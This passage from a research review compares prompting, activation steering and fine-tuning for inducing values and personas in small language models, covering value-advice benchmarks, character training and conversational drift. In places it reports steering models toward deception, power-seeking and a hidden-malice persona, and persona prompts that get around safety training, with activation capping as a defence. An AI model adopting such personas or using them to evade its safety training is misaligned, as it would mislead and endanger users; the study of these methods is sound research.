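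A vector taken from prompted answers also doesn't fully reproduce the prompt's effect. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) explains that a prompt influences later tokens through attention, the part of each layer that lets a token draw on earlier ones. Different tokens can draw on the prompt to different degrees. In the holiday answer, for example, the model might rely heavily on the instruction to favour tradition when it chooses between "stay" and "go", and hardly at all when it writes "the". Han and colleagues lost this variation because they averaged over all the tokens in an answer and added the same vector at every position. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) likewise found that popular steering methods don't reproduce how prompts work.

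## Which method does best in side-by-side tests?

Poole and Jahanbakhsh made the most direct comparison, testing prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning on the same advice questions for the same users. On their main model, Llama 3.1 8B, a prompt naming the right values and a set of fine-tuned adapters matched users' priorities about equally well. Steering alone did slightly worse, and adding steering or adapters to the prompt worked best. Other studies rank the methods differently, largely because they used different prompts, vectors and tasks.

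### Choosing two values for each question

Poole and Jahanbakhsh had language models write 1,501 dilemmas, about a dozen for each of 132 pairs of values from different higher-order groups. In one dilemma, the organiser of a small town's summer festival could host a wingfoil show that would excite teenagers but might damage a recovering seagrass bed.

The users were 152 of the 959 Americans who had filled in the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). For each of the 19 values, the researchers chose eight people who ranked it highest and whose profiles differed as much as possible. People with unusual priorities therefore affect the results more than they would in a random sample.

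Most questions involve only a few of a user's 19 values, so a language model rates each value's relevance to the question as *r* = 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers multiply this by the user's centred score *u*, which is positive for values she rates above her own average. The two values with the highest product *u* × *r* become the targets. Here is how this would work for an invented user who asks the holiday question.

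| Value | User's score *u* | Relevance *r* | *u* × *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Tradition | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Interpersonal conformity | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Caring | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Achievement | −0.4 | 1 | −0.4 |
| Stimulation | −1.1 | 0.5 | −0.55 |

The targets are tradition and caring. Nature matters most to this user, but it has nothing to do with the holiday. Conformity matters more to her than caring does, but it scores lower because it is only partly relevant. The formula would fail for a user who rates every relevant value below her own average, because irrelevant values score 0, which would then be the highest score.

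Each method then targets the same two values. The selected-value prompt names and defines them, includes an instruction to favour them, and lists up to two relevant values to play down (here, achievement and stimulation). Steering adds the vectors for both target values at strength 1 in layers 15 to 21. Fine-tuning uses a LoRA adapter for each target value, which the researchers had trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of opposing advice.

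### The eight conditions

For comparison, the researchers also ran the model with no information about the user, with the user's demographics, and with the user's full value profile sorted into five levels of priority. In each personalised condition, the model answered 132 new dilemmas for each of the 152 users, for a total of 20,064 answers.

In the table, "match" is the Spearman correlation between a user's priorities and the values that GPT-4o-mini found in the answer. "Logic" is GPT-4o's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the reasons support the recommendation.

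| Condition | Match, Llama 3.1 8B | Logic, Llama 3.1 8B | Match, Qwen3-8B | Logic, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.131 | 4.00 | 0.096 | 4.07 |
| Demographics | 0.133 | 3.95 | 0.083 | 4.01 |
| Full profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 | 0.399 | 2.90 |
| Steering | 0.336 | 3.46 | 0.343 | 3.24 |
| Selected-value prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 | 0.541 | 3.49 |
| LoRA | 0.377 | 3.70 | 0.249 | 3.98 |
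| Steering and selected-value prompt | 0.478 | 3.16 | 0.543 | 2.74 |
| LoRA and selected-value prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 | 0.593 | 3.30 |

On Llama, the selected-value prompt scored as well as LoRA on match and slightly better on logic, without any training. Steering scored lower than both methods on both measures. Adding LoRA to the prompt raised match by 0.15 but lowered logic by 0.40 points. Adding steering raised match by 0.11 but lowered logic by 0.65 points.

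Even the best combination often got the user's top value wrong. The overlap between the top value in the user's profile and the top value in the answer averaged 0.41, where 1 is complete agreement. It averaged 0.22 when the model was given no information about the user.

The prompt alone worked much better on Qwen than on Llama, so the other methods had less room to improve on it. Adding steering to the prompt raised the match by only 0.002 and lowered the logic score by 0.74. LoRA and steering, each used alone, also ranked in the reverse of their order on Llama. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tuned steering less for Qwen, so they treat these results as a check on the overall pattern.

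The selected-value prompt beat the full profile on both models. The researchers attribute this to focusing on the relevant values, but telling the model which values to play down seems to matter just as much. In a separate run on 10,032 answers per version, removing the low-priority values from the prompt lowered the match from 0.363 to 0.295, almost exactly the full profile's score in the main test. Naming two values to favour may therefore have helped little unless the prompt also named the values they should outweigh.

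Some features of the test favour the targeted methods. The same classifier selected the target values and determined which values counted toward the score. If it wrongly marked tradition as relevant, a targeted method would still score well for following that mistake, while the full-profile prompt did not include the classifier's selections. The vectors and adapters also had an advantage because they were trained on ten dilemmas for each pair of values and tested on another dilemma about the same pair, written by the same models. The researchers leave tests on real users' questions to future work.

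### Human readers saw a smaller change

To check GPT-4o-mini's ratings, Poole and Jahanbakhsh asked 51 people to rate how strongly answers expressed particular values, from 1 to 6. Each person read five answers from the model without personalisation and five from the model with the selected-value prompt. Ratings of the target values averaged 4.44 without the prompt and 4.62 with it, a gain of 0.19 when calculated from the unrounded averages (*p* = 0.031). Ratings of other relevant values rose by 0.01, and those of irrelevant values didn't change.

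The prompt therefore seems to have raised the right values, but only by about 4% of the scale's range. Random disagreement between readers mostly averages out over 510 answers, so it can't easily explain such a small gain.

A small change in ratings can still produce a large change in rank correlation. Suppose only two values are relevant and the user puts tradition above caring. An answer rated 4.0 for tradition and 4.1 for caring has a correlation of −1 with her priorities. Raising the tradition rating by 0.2 changes the correlation to 1. The average may also combine cases where the recommendation reversed with cases where it stayed the same because the default advice already suited the user.

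Poole and Jahanbakhsh used the prompt in their test with human readers because it was the most conservative choice. Fine-tuning might also change an answer's style, which could influence the readers. So nobody has checked whether people also see the larger gains that the combined methods showed with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

LoRA reduced logic scores less in human ratings than in GPT-4o's. In a second study, 52 people rated the logic of answers at an average of 4.10 without personalisation, 4.04 with the selected-value prompt and 3.88 with both LoRA and the prompt. GPT-4o's averages were 3.97, 3.88 and 3.41. The combined method therefore lowered the average by 0.22 points in the human ratings and 0.56 in GPT-4o's. Neither human study included steering, although GPT-4o gave it the lowest logic scores.

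### Are some values harder to induce?

The match also depended on the user's top value. These results are for Llama 3.1 8B, and the last column shows how much LoRA with the prompt improved on the model's default.

| User's top value | No information | Selected-value prompt | Steering | LoRA | LoRA and prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
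| Tradition | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Stimulation | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Achievement | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Dominance | −0.04 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

Poole and Jahanbakhsh conclude that self-enhancement values, such as achievement and dominance, are the hardest to steer toward. They conjecture that this is due to cautious, prosocial training, which they suspect also tilts the default advice. They didn't test this conjecture, which they could have done, for example, by repeating the experiment on a model before its safety training.

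The gains only partly support the conclusion. Users who put dominance first ended with the worst match, but they gained more than users who put tradition first. They finished behind because the model's default advice suited them so badly. The same was true on Qwen, where the gains were 0.56 for dominance and 0.46 for tradition. The gains for achievement, 0.32 on Llama and 0.39 on Qwen, fit the conclusion better. The default tilt in the models' advice clearly explains the poor starting point, but it doesn't show whether dominance is also harder to raise.

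These figures also describe groups of people rather than single values. Every user received all 132 dilemmas, but the researchers built only about 14 of them, on average, around each value. Most of the score for a user who puts dominance first therefore comes from dilemmas about other values, where her other priorities matter more.

More direct tests have given mixed results. Jin and colleagues found that ConVA had less success with power than with most other values, and Feng and colleagues could barely raise a self-interest score. But Bas and Novak, who studied 50 behaviours, list power-seeking among those where steering had the largest advantage over prompting. Their comparison would favour steering if the model resisted a prompt telling it to seek power.

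### The missing role-play condition

None of the eight conditions asked the model to play a person who holds the value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's demographic prompt is a weak substitute for role-play, because the model still acts as an adviser and has to infer the user's values from age, gender, politics and ethnicity.

*Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) uses a prompt that would be a fairer test. It begins "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power" and then describes what that person cares about, such as prestige and control over others. The study uses prompts like this for all ten of Schwartz's original values on seven models, including Qwen3-235B. Adding one to Poole and Jahanbakhsh's comparison could have shown whether taking on a character helps or hurts when the prompt also states the target value, which the failure of the demographic prompt doesn't show.

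### Steering works better for traits than for identities

Bas and Novak compared steering with role-play prompts, though not for human values. Their prompts began with "You are" and a description of the target, followed by the question. They covered five kinds of behaviour, and GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the target.

| Kind of behaviour | Examples | Steering | Role-play prompt, Llama |
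|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Agreeableness, openness | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment | Deception, power-seeking | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types | Pirate, vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The fifth category, style and format, gave uneven results. Steering could produce double spacing but often did worse than the prompt at producing capital letters.

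Bas and Novak's explanation is that steering can strengthen a tendency the model already has but can't supply knowledge. A vector for Marie Curie may make an answer sound more scientific without adding facts about her life. A value such as tradition is probably closer to a personality trait than to a public figure, so these results suggest steering could induce it. Playing a traditional person convincingly is harder, because the model also needs to know which customs that person keeps.

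However, the trait scores don't measure how much steering damages the rest of the answer. Across all trials, steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance to the question and 49.3 for coherence, while prompted answers averaged about 80 and 88. These averages exaggerate the damage at a sensible steering strength if they include the strongest settings the researchers tried.

Damage to the model could even raise some of the scores. Steering increased the hallucination score by more than 60 points compared with prompting, and a model that has lost track of the question is likely to make things up. Bas and Novak name fine-tuning as a third method but report no results for it.

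### AxBench, where prompting won

The standard test for topics rather than traits is *AxBench*, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in January 2025. They had two Gemma 2 models answer ordinary instructions while bringing in an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tested 500 concepts per setting.

An LLM judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (*c*), following the instruction (*i*) and fluency (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

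score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*).

An answer rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5 overall. The overall score is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0, as when an answer discusses the bridge at length but ignores the user's request.

Wu and colleagues found that prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning, and that steering was mostly far behind. The first five rows below give their scores for steering at layer 20. The last two rows show newer methods from *Steer Like the LLM*.

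| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Vector trained on examples (ReFT-r1) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Average difference in activations | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Fixed push in every layer, trained to imitate a prompt | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Variable push in every layer, trained to imitate a prompt | 0.871 | 1.120 |

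The result was a setback for sparse autoencoders in particular. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express each activation as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers hope that each direction, called a feature, corresponds to one understandable concept. They can steer a model by setting a feature to a high value.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) argues that AxBench underrated steering with features because its feature labels were poor. If a language model has labelled a feature "baseball" but the feature represents competition, turning it up won't produce text about baseball. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features with the tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the best matches and tuned the steering strength separately for each one. On topics from several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA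 had in AxBench, but below prompting.

This is good evidence that labels were part of the problem, but it doesn't show that sparse autoencoders match LoRA. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, while the sparse autoencoder score comes from new topics, chosen because a feature matched them well. Prompting also scored higher on the new topics, which suggests they were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to a model and see more use for it in research than in products.

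AxBench measures whether a model can bring up a topic, which is closer to mentioning a value than to favouring it. For example, a model could pass an AxBench-style test for tradition by mentioning family customs in an answer about spreadsheets.

### Training steering to imitate a prompt

If prompts work better than steering vectors, researchers can try to learn the steering from the prompt. *Steer Like the LLM* does this by having the model answer questions with a prompt for the target behaviour. An LLM judge removes answers that are incoherent or don't show the behaviour. The researchers then run each remaining answer through the model with and without the prompt. The difference between the two activations at each token is the prompt's effect on the activations there.

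Because these pushes vary from token to token, the method trains a vector *z* along with a small function λ that sets the strength from the token's own activation *h*:

new activation = *h* + αλ(*h*)*z*, where λ(*h*) = max(0, *w* · *h* + *b*).

Training adjusts *z*, *w* and *b* to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones. Suppose each activation has two numbers, with *w* = (1, 0) and *b* = −1. A token with activation (3, 1) gets a strength of 2, while one with (0.5, 2) gets 0.

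The study compared methods on three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers adjusted each method's strength until its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. The table gives average trait scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
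| Trained fixed push, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained variable push, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The variable push beat the prompt on all three models, but only by about a point on the two Llama models. The fixed push did nearly as well, and better on the smallest model. Most of the improvement over the simple vector therefore seems to come from training a push for every layer, not from varying the push between tokens.

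Steering did worse than prompting on formatting instructions, such as writing a set number of sections. Gemma 2 9B followed 85.7% of them when prompted and at most 71.9% when steered. Some of these instructions contain a number that a single vector can't represent. Combining the two methods raised the figure to as much as 93.1%, so steering could still improve on a prompt that already worked.

The method also needs a working prompt to learn from. For a human value, the trained steering might also copy the prompt's faults, including the narrower wording that Han and colleagues found in prompted answers. *Steer Like the LLM* didn't test human values, so this is only a possibility.

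### Why the rankings disagree

The best method can depend on how specific the target is. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested each target at three levels of specificity in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* For autonomy, which is close to Schwartz's self-direction, the broadest level only requires an answer that favours autonomy. The middle level requires the answer to favour it through self-directed choices, and the narrowest requires the word "self-authored". These are the scores for personality targets on Gemma 2 9B, on a scale from 0 to 4 that combines how well the answer expresses the target, how fluent it is and how well it follows the instruction.

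| Method | Broad aim | Way of expressing it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| Prompt | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.10 | 3.27 | 3.47 |
| Average difference in activations | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| Trained vector (RePS) | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |

Prompting and steering are almost level on broad aims, but the simple steering vector fails completely on exact wording. The averages over all targets and levels, 3.10 for the prompt and 1.98 for the simple vector, therefore overstate prompting's advantage for someone with a broad aim, such as getting advice that favours tradition.

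A better prompt can also change which method scores highest. On Llama 3.1 8B, the plain prompt scored 2.46 for broad personality targets, behind the simple vector (2.58) and the trained one (2.97). Adding three examples to the prompt raised its score to 3.25. A better prompt could also overtake ConVA, which was compared with a one-line prompt.

"Steering" also covers a wide range of methods. In *Steer Like the LLM*, trait scores on Llama 3.1 8B ranged from about 30 to over 90 depending on the choice of vector and layers, a much larger difference than that between the best steering method and the prompt. Researchers also rarely tune the methods they compare equally. Xu and colleagues used separate validation questions to find the best strength for each steering method, but they used standard prompts without a similar search for the best wording.

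The result also depends on the scoring rule, because some rules count only the target behaviour. In Bas and Novak's test, steering scored 90.8 for personality traits and prompting scored 87.9. If the steered answers had the study's average relevance and coherence, a harmonic mean like AxBench's would be about 55 for steering and 85 for prompting. Judges can also score the target incorrectly. Jørgensen and Hansen found texts that were exactly on topic but had received a concept score of 0.

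Finally, the effect of a method depends on the model. Adding VIAS to a values prompt produced a large gain on Phi-3.5-mini but small, uncertain ones on two other models. All of these comparisons tested steering and fine-tuning only on small open models, with at most 9 billion parameters. Poole and Jahanbakhsh could test only prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a larger commercial model. The selected-value prompt raised its match from 0.064 to 0.354, slightly below Llama's 0.372 and far below Qwen's 0.541. A larger model therefore doesn't necessarily follow a value prompt more closely, and steering or fine-tuning might have improved Gemini's match more than Qwen's.

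## Does the value hold across inputs, contrary instructions and long conversations?

Most of the results so far are averages over answers to single questions. They don't show whether an induced value holds on every question, survives an instruction to drop it or lasts through a long conversation.

### Steering can help on average and backfire on many inputs

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect of steering on individual questions instead of the average effect. They used contrastive activation addition (CAA) to make vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about a model's attitudes and persona. They steered two models, now several generations old, at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength, they measured the model's preference for the target answer as its score for that answer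 minus its score for the opposite one. The slope of the line fitted to these points is the question's "steerability".

Suppose that raising the steering strength from 0 to 1 increases the model's preference for the target behaviour by 2 on one question and lowers it by 1 on another. The average slope of 0.5 looks like a modest success, even though steering backfired on half the questions. Tan and colleagues found that steerability varied widely within every set of questions, and that in several sets steering lowered the preference on almost half of them. Corrigibility, which Panickssery and colleagues had steered successfully, was one of the more dependable behaviours.

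The answer format caused part of the variation. The researchers had balanced the training questions so that A and B marked the target answer equally often. Even so, many vectors worked better when the target answer was one letter rather than the other, and the letter that worked better differed from set to set. Balancing a feature in the training examples therefore doesn't guarantee that the feature won't affect the vector.

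Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. So if a vector for tradition works erratically in one model, switching models may not help much.

Later work partly explains the variation. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested vectors made with seven types of prompt. All seven types worked on average but often backfired, and none was clearly best. Agreement among the contrastive pairs predicted reliability better than prompt type did. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), a master's thesis covering 36 of these question sets, measures agreement by comparing each pair's difference in activations with the average difference. The invented example below shows why the average alone isn't enough.

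| | Differences for two pairs | Average (the steering vector) | Cosine of each difference with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that agree | (2, 1) and (2, −1) | (2, 0) | 0.89 |
| Pairs that disagree | (2, 6) and (2, −6) | (2, 0) | 0.32 |

Both sets of pairs produce the same vector, but it describes neither pair in the second set well. This could happen with tradition if half the pairs were about religious observance and half about family habits. Braun found that steering was more reliable when the cosines were higher. Researchers can calculate the cosines before steering anything and use them to spot a vector that is likely to fail.

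Braun also found that steering worked better when the two groups of example activations were well separated along the steering direction. This can be true even though Bas and Novak found almost no relationship between steering success and the distance between the groups, because separation also depends on how widely each group is spread. Two distant groups can still overlap.

These results don't show how to fix the problem. Even ConVA, which varies the steering strength, wouldn't help on an input where the direction is wrong. The studies also used multiple-choice questions and didn't test Schwartz's values, so they don't show how often a tradition vector has the opposite of its intended effect on advice questions.

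### Training a character with a constitution

Contrary instructions also weaken steering. When Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour, the steering vectors generally still worked, but less well on average. The more the instructions changed the model's unsteered behaviour, the worse the vectors tended to transfer. ConVA, however, withstood a single contrary prompt.

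Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, compared how well personas instilled by prompting, steering and fine-tuning persisted when the model was told to drop them. They trained 11 personas into each of three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B).

| What the persona mainly changes | Personas |
|---|---|
| Values | Flourishing (the good of humanity), loving (care for all living beings), misaligned (hidden malice) |
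| Attitudes that could also affect advice | Sycophantic, nonchalant, impulsive, remorseful |
| Style | Sarcastic, humorous, poetic, mathematical |

Maiya and colleagues identify the three in the first row as the most directly related to values. The other eight are harder to classify. For example, a nonchalant assistant, which treats most things as no big deal, might well give different advice about missing the family holiday, while a poetic one could give the same advice in different words.

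The flourishing and loving personas are close to Schwartz's universalism and benevolence, which models already tend to favour. Only the misaligned persona goes against those defaults, and no persona represents tradition, security or achievement.

Training begins with a constitution, a handwritten list of about ten first-person statements, such as "I deeply love humanity and have humanity's best interests at heart" for the flourishing persona. The method then has two stages.

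The first is direct preference optimisation (DPO) with LoRA adapters. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, acts as the teacher and answers each question with the constitution in its system prompt. The small model answers the same question without it. DPO then trains the small model to favour the teacher's answer over its own. The researchers also added a term to the loss to keep the teacher's answer from becoming less likely, which can happen with plain DPO.

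Different models wrote the two answers in each of these pairs, so the small model learns whatever is distinctive about GLM's writing as well as the persona.

In the second stage, the small model produces its own training data. It answers ten prompts about itself 1,000 times each, for example by writing a Wikipedia-style biography of its character and beliefs. It also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers fine-tune it on all 12,000 texts to fill in details of the character that the constitution leaves out.

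### Telling the model to drop the character

Maiya and colleagues gave each model 500 new prompts and added one of eight instructions to break character, such as "Only respond in a way that feels most like you". A separate classifier then predicted which of the 11 personas had written each answer, and a correct prediction meant that the model had stayed in character.

System prompts did badly because the models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering held up much better on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. The researchers set the steering strength by hand for each model, so a poorly chosen strength may partly explain the Qwen result. Fine-tuning had the highest average score across the three models, and DPO worked better with the self-generated texts than alone.

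The test is less adversarial than it sounds, because four of the eight instructions tell the model to stop role-playing, ignore earlier instructions about style or answer as itself. A model that training has made sarcastic by default can obey all of these and still be sarcastic. If it does stay sarcastic, that is reasonable evidence that training changes the default while a prompt adds a role on top of it, as the researchers wanted to show. The other four instructions, which ask for a neutral style or a standard assistant, better test whether the sarcasm withstands contrary instructions.

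None of the eight instructions tells the model to stop favouring a value or gives it a reason to. A bank's customer, for example, is more likely to say "I've been with you for twenty years, so surely you can skip the identity check" than to ask for a neutral tone. The classifier could recognise the loving persona by its warm wording even if the persona's recommendations had changed. Most of the 11 personas in the average also aren't mainly about values.

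A second test put an out-of-character answer into the conversation. The original model answered the first question, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the next reply. The first two rows below show how well the classifier recognised the persona in that reply (1 is perfect). The other rows show how often an LLM judge found the fully trained model's answers to the 500 prompts more coherent than another method's.

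| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona recognised, DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Persona recognised, full training | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than system prompt | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| More coherent than steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |
| More coherent than DPO only | 77% | 75% | 88% |

The self-generated texts clearly helped the models return to character after one ordinary answer. This matters because an assistant's earlier replies stay in the conversation and influence later ones.

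Training beat steering on coherence for all three models. In one example, a steered sarcastic reply about vaccines broke down into a long chain of hyphenated words. Training's advantage over prompting on Gemma is too small to distinguish from a tie, since the standard error is 6 points. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, may also have favoured the trained models because they had learned to imitate its answers. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges could introduce bias and circularity, and suggest adding human raters and other judges.

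They also report that training had little effect on general ability, except for the misaligned persona. That matches the Llama results, where the loving persona lowered five benchmark scores by at most 2.2 points. But on Qwen, the loving persona lowered the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, from 54.7 to 47.4, and raised the score on a test of pronoun understanding by more than 10 points.

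### Which traits does the trained model prefer?

Maiya and colleagues also wanted a measure that didn't rely on a model describing itself. They gave each model two traits from a list of 144, such as "gentle" and "blunt", and told it to adopt one without naming its choice. The model then answered a real user's request, and the judge guessed which trait it had chosen. From 25,000 such answers, they calculated an Elo score for each trait, the kind of rating used for chess players. On the standard chess scale, if one trait scored 200 points higher than another, the judge would pick it over the other about 76% of the time.

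The loving and flourishing personas made models less inclined to choose traits such as arrogance. The flourishing persona made models favor ethics more and sycophancy less, while the loving persona made them gentler and more contemplative, so the method can distinguish personas with similar constitutions. The misaligned persona made models more argumentative and less remorseful.

The constitutions mostly describe desired behaviour, so Maiya and colleagues take the drop in opposing traits as a sign that the models learned the spirit of the text. Some traits had to fall, though, because a trait gains Elo points only when another loses them. The evidence is therefore that the opposing traits fell rather than others. The same applies to centred scores on the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), where a rise in some values forces others down.

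Training the three models to be loving also made them more alike. The average rank correlation between their trait scores rose from 0.44 to 0.87. Some convergence was likely because all three learned from the same teacher and the same constitution. The traits are mostly styles of interaction, so the scores are weak evidence of how a model weighs competing values.

### Do expressed values survive a change of topic?

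An assistant might favour tradition when a conversation begins with the holiday question but not after twenty messages about chess. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) tested for this kind of change in 21 models, all now old. Each model played 60 characters from Tolkien's books or 50 real people, chatted with a copy of itself about grammar, jokes, poems, history or chess, and then answered the 40-item PVQ. The experiment measured values directly, though mostly by questionnaire.

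The researchers distinguish two kinds of stability. Suppose Ruth scores 5 on tradition and 4 on benevolence after a chat about chess, while Sam scores 4 and 3. After a chat about jokes, Ruth scores 4 and 3, and Sam scores 5 and 4. Each still puts tradition above benevolence, so each one's priorities are stable (ipsative stability). But Sam is now more traditional than Ruth, so they lack rank-order stability, which means keeping the same order relative to each other.

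Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, the most stable model, had a rank-order stability of 0.43 for the fictional characters and 0.50 for the real people. In studies of humans, the figure was 0.57 over two years of childhood and 0.66 over eight years of early adulthood. The models scored lower than humans even though a short chat about chess should change a person's values far less than eight years of life. Some of the instability may be noise in the answers, though, because the answer options appeared in a random order.

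As conversations grew from 3 messages to 43, Mixtral's rank-order stability for the fictional characters fell from 0.42 to about 0.16. Kovač and colleagues found that it fell because the characters were drifting toward the same set of values, even though each character's own priorities stayed similar from topic to topic. An experimenter who checks only that a character's answers are consistent would therefore miss this drift.

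The models' choices were often unstable too. When the characters decided how many coins to give a beggar, no model's rank-order stability was above 0.31. In the most stable models, characters who scored higher on benevolence tended to give more, but the correlation was below 0.3. This fits the other evidence that stated values predict choices imperfectly.

### Why some studies find drift and others don't

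More recent studies also find that a prompt's effect fades. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) set a value and its intensity in the first turn only, then asked the model 100 value questions in a single conversation. The effects of strong instructions for and against benevolence both faded toward neutral, with the negative one fading slightly faster. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) measured character more broadly, including knowledge, style and personality traits. Over long dialogues, models became less faithful to their assigned personas and moved toward their ordinary personalities. The decline was larger in conversations about completing a task than in those about the persona.

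*Model vs. User* (2026) found that value expression also changed in conversations without steering, often starting strong and becoming milder, so a fading value doesn't always mean that an instruction is losing its effect. In one test, the researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B from universalism toward power, and all four methods worked for the first three or four turns. By turn 7, the model with a system prompt had returned to favouring universalism, while the one steered with CAA had drifted back toward neutral without a lasting reversal. An average over the whole conversation would still have indicated success, so researchers need to report results turn by turn and compare them with an unsteered conversation.

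Two other studies found little drift. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave simulated people value profiles and had them talk to one another. By the stricter of its two measures, values drifted in only 1.9% of personas with GPT-4o and 6.4% with Gemma-4-E4B, the least stable model. However, the study compared each persona's first two conversations with its full history, which includes those two, so it tends to understate any change. A persona could also be stable without ever matching its assigned profile.

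*ANIMASK* (2026) had six models play characters through whole stories. With an explicit persona, scores for knowledge, relationships and traits averaged between 87 and 96 out of 100, and the typical run showed no decline. Without it, the model inferred the character from the story so far and matched the persona less closely as the transcript grew. The study excluded characters whose persona had no detectable effect, 17% of characters for GPT and 34% for Qwen, so the remaining ones were probably easier to sustain.

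The type of conversation may explain much of the disagreement. Unlike a chat about chess, a story keeps prompting the model to act in character. *Persistent Personas?* also reports a larger decline during tasks, which would fit this explanation. A bank's assistant spends most of its time on tasks, so the less encouraging results probably better predict how it would behave.

### Drifting away from the assistant

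In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far models with no induced value or persona moved from their usual character as a helpful assistant. They had three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each model, they subtracted the average activations for these roles from the average for its default behaviour. An answer's position along the resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, shows how close it is to the default.

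Other models then played users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The tested models stayed near their default when helping with code or writing, but all three drifted away from it when a user was working through emotional problems or asking philosophical questions about AI.

The user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis. That message therefore seems to matter more than the number of turns, although it also depends on the conversation before it. If the same is true of values, a model could quickly stop expressing a value in an emotional exchange and express it again when the user returns to a practical question.

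Lu and colleagues limited the drift with a method they call activation capping. If *v* is the axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the lowest allowed position along it, they replace each activation *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0).

Suppose *v* = (1, 0) and τ = 2. The activation (1, 3) is below the limit, so it becomes (2, 3), while (3, 3) stays the same. Like ConVA, the method changes an activation only as much as necessary. Applied at several layers, it cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that use a persona to get around safety training, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the best of many settings using the same kinds of test, so the result may slightly overstate how well the method works.

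The same formula could put a floor under the expression of tradition or conformity, along with any unwanted traits mixed into the value vector.

### A persistent value is harder to change

In Maiya and colleagues' test, a model fails if it stops being sarcastic when the user asks for a neutral tone, even though a user tired of the sarcasm would want it to stop. A model that resists contrary instructions will also resist a user who asked for advice favouring tradition last year but wants to put her career first this year.

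Training can make a model respond less to persona prompts even when nobody is trying to make a value persistent. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) studied models trained with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Their performance on such tasks changed less when a system prompt gave them a persona, but they were also worse at staying in character when a user wanted one. Much of this evidence comes from comparing different model families, which may also differ in other ways.

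Training can also make a model more resistant to harmful instructions without making it less responsive to helpful ones. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) tested a model trained to show beneficial traits. A prompt to adopt a harmful medical persona lowered its score from 0.455 to 0.336, a smaller drop than the comparison model's. A prompt to adopt a careful medical persona raised its score by 0.093, about the same as the comparison model's gain of 0.088.

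That works when almost everyone agrees on which instruction is harmful. Tradition and achievement are both reasonable priorities, so whether a model should switch from one to the other depends on who asks. A bank, for example, wants its assistant to ignore a customer's request to relax the rules but to comply when the bank changes them.

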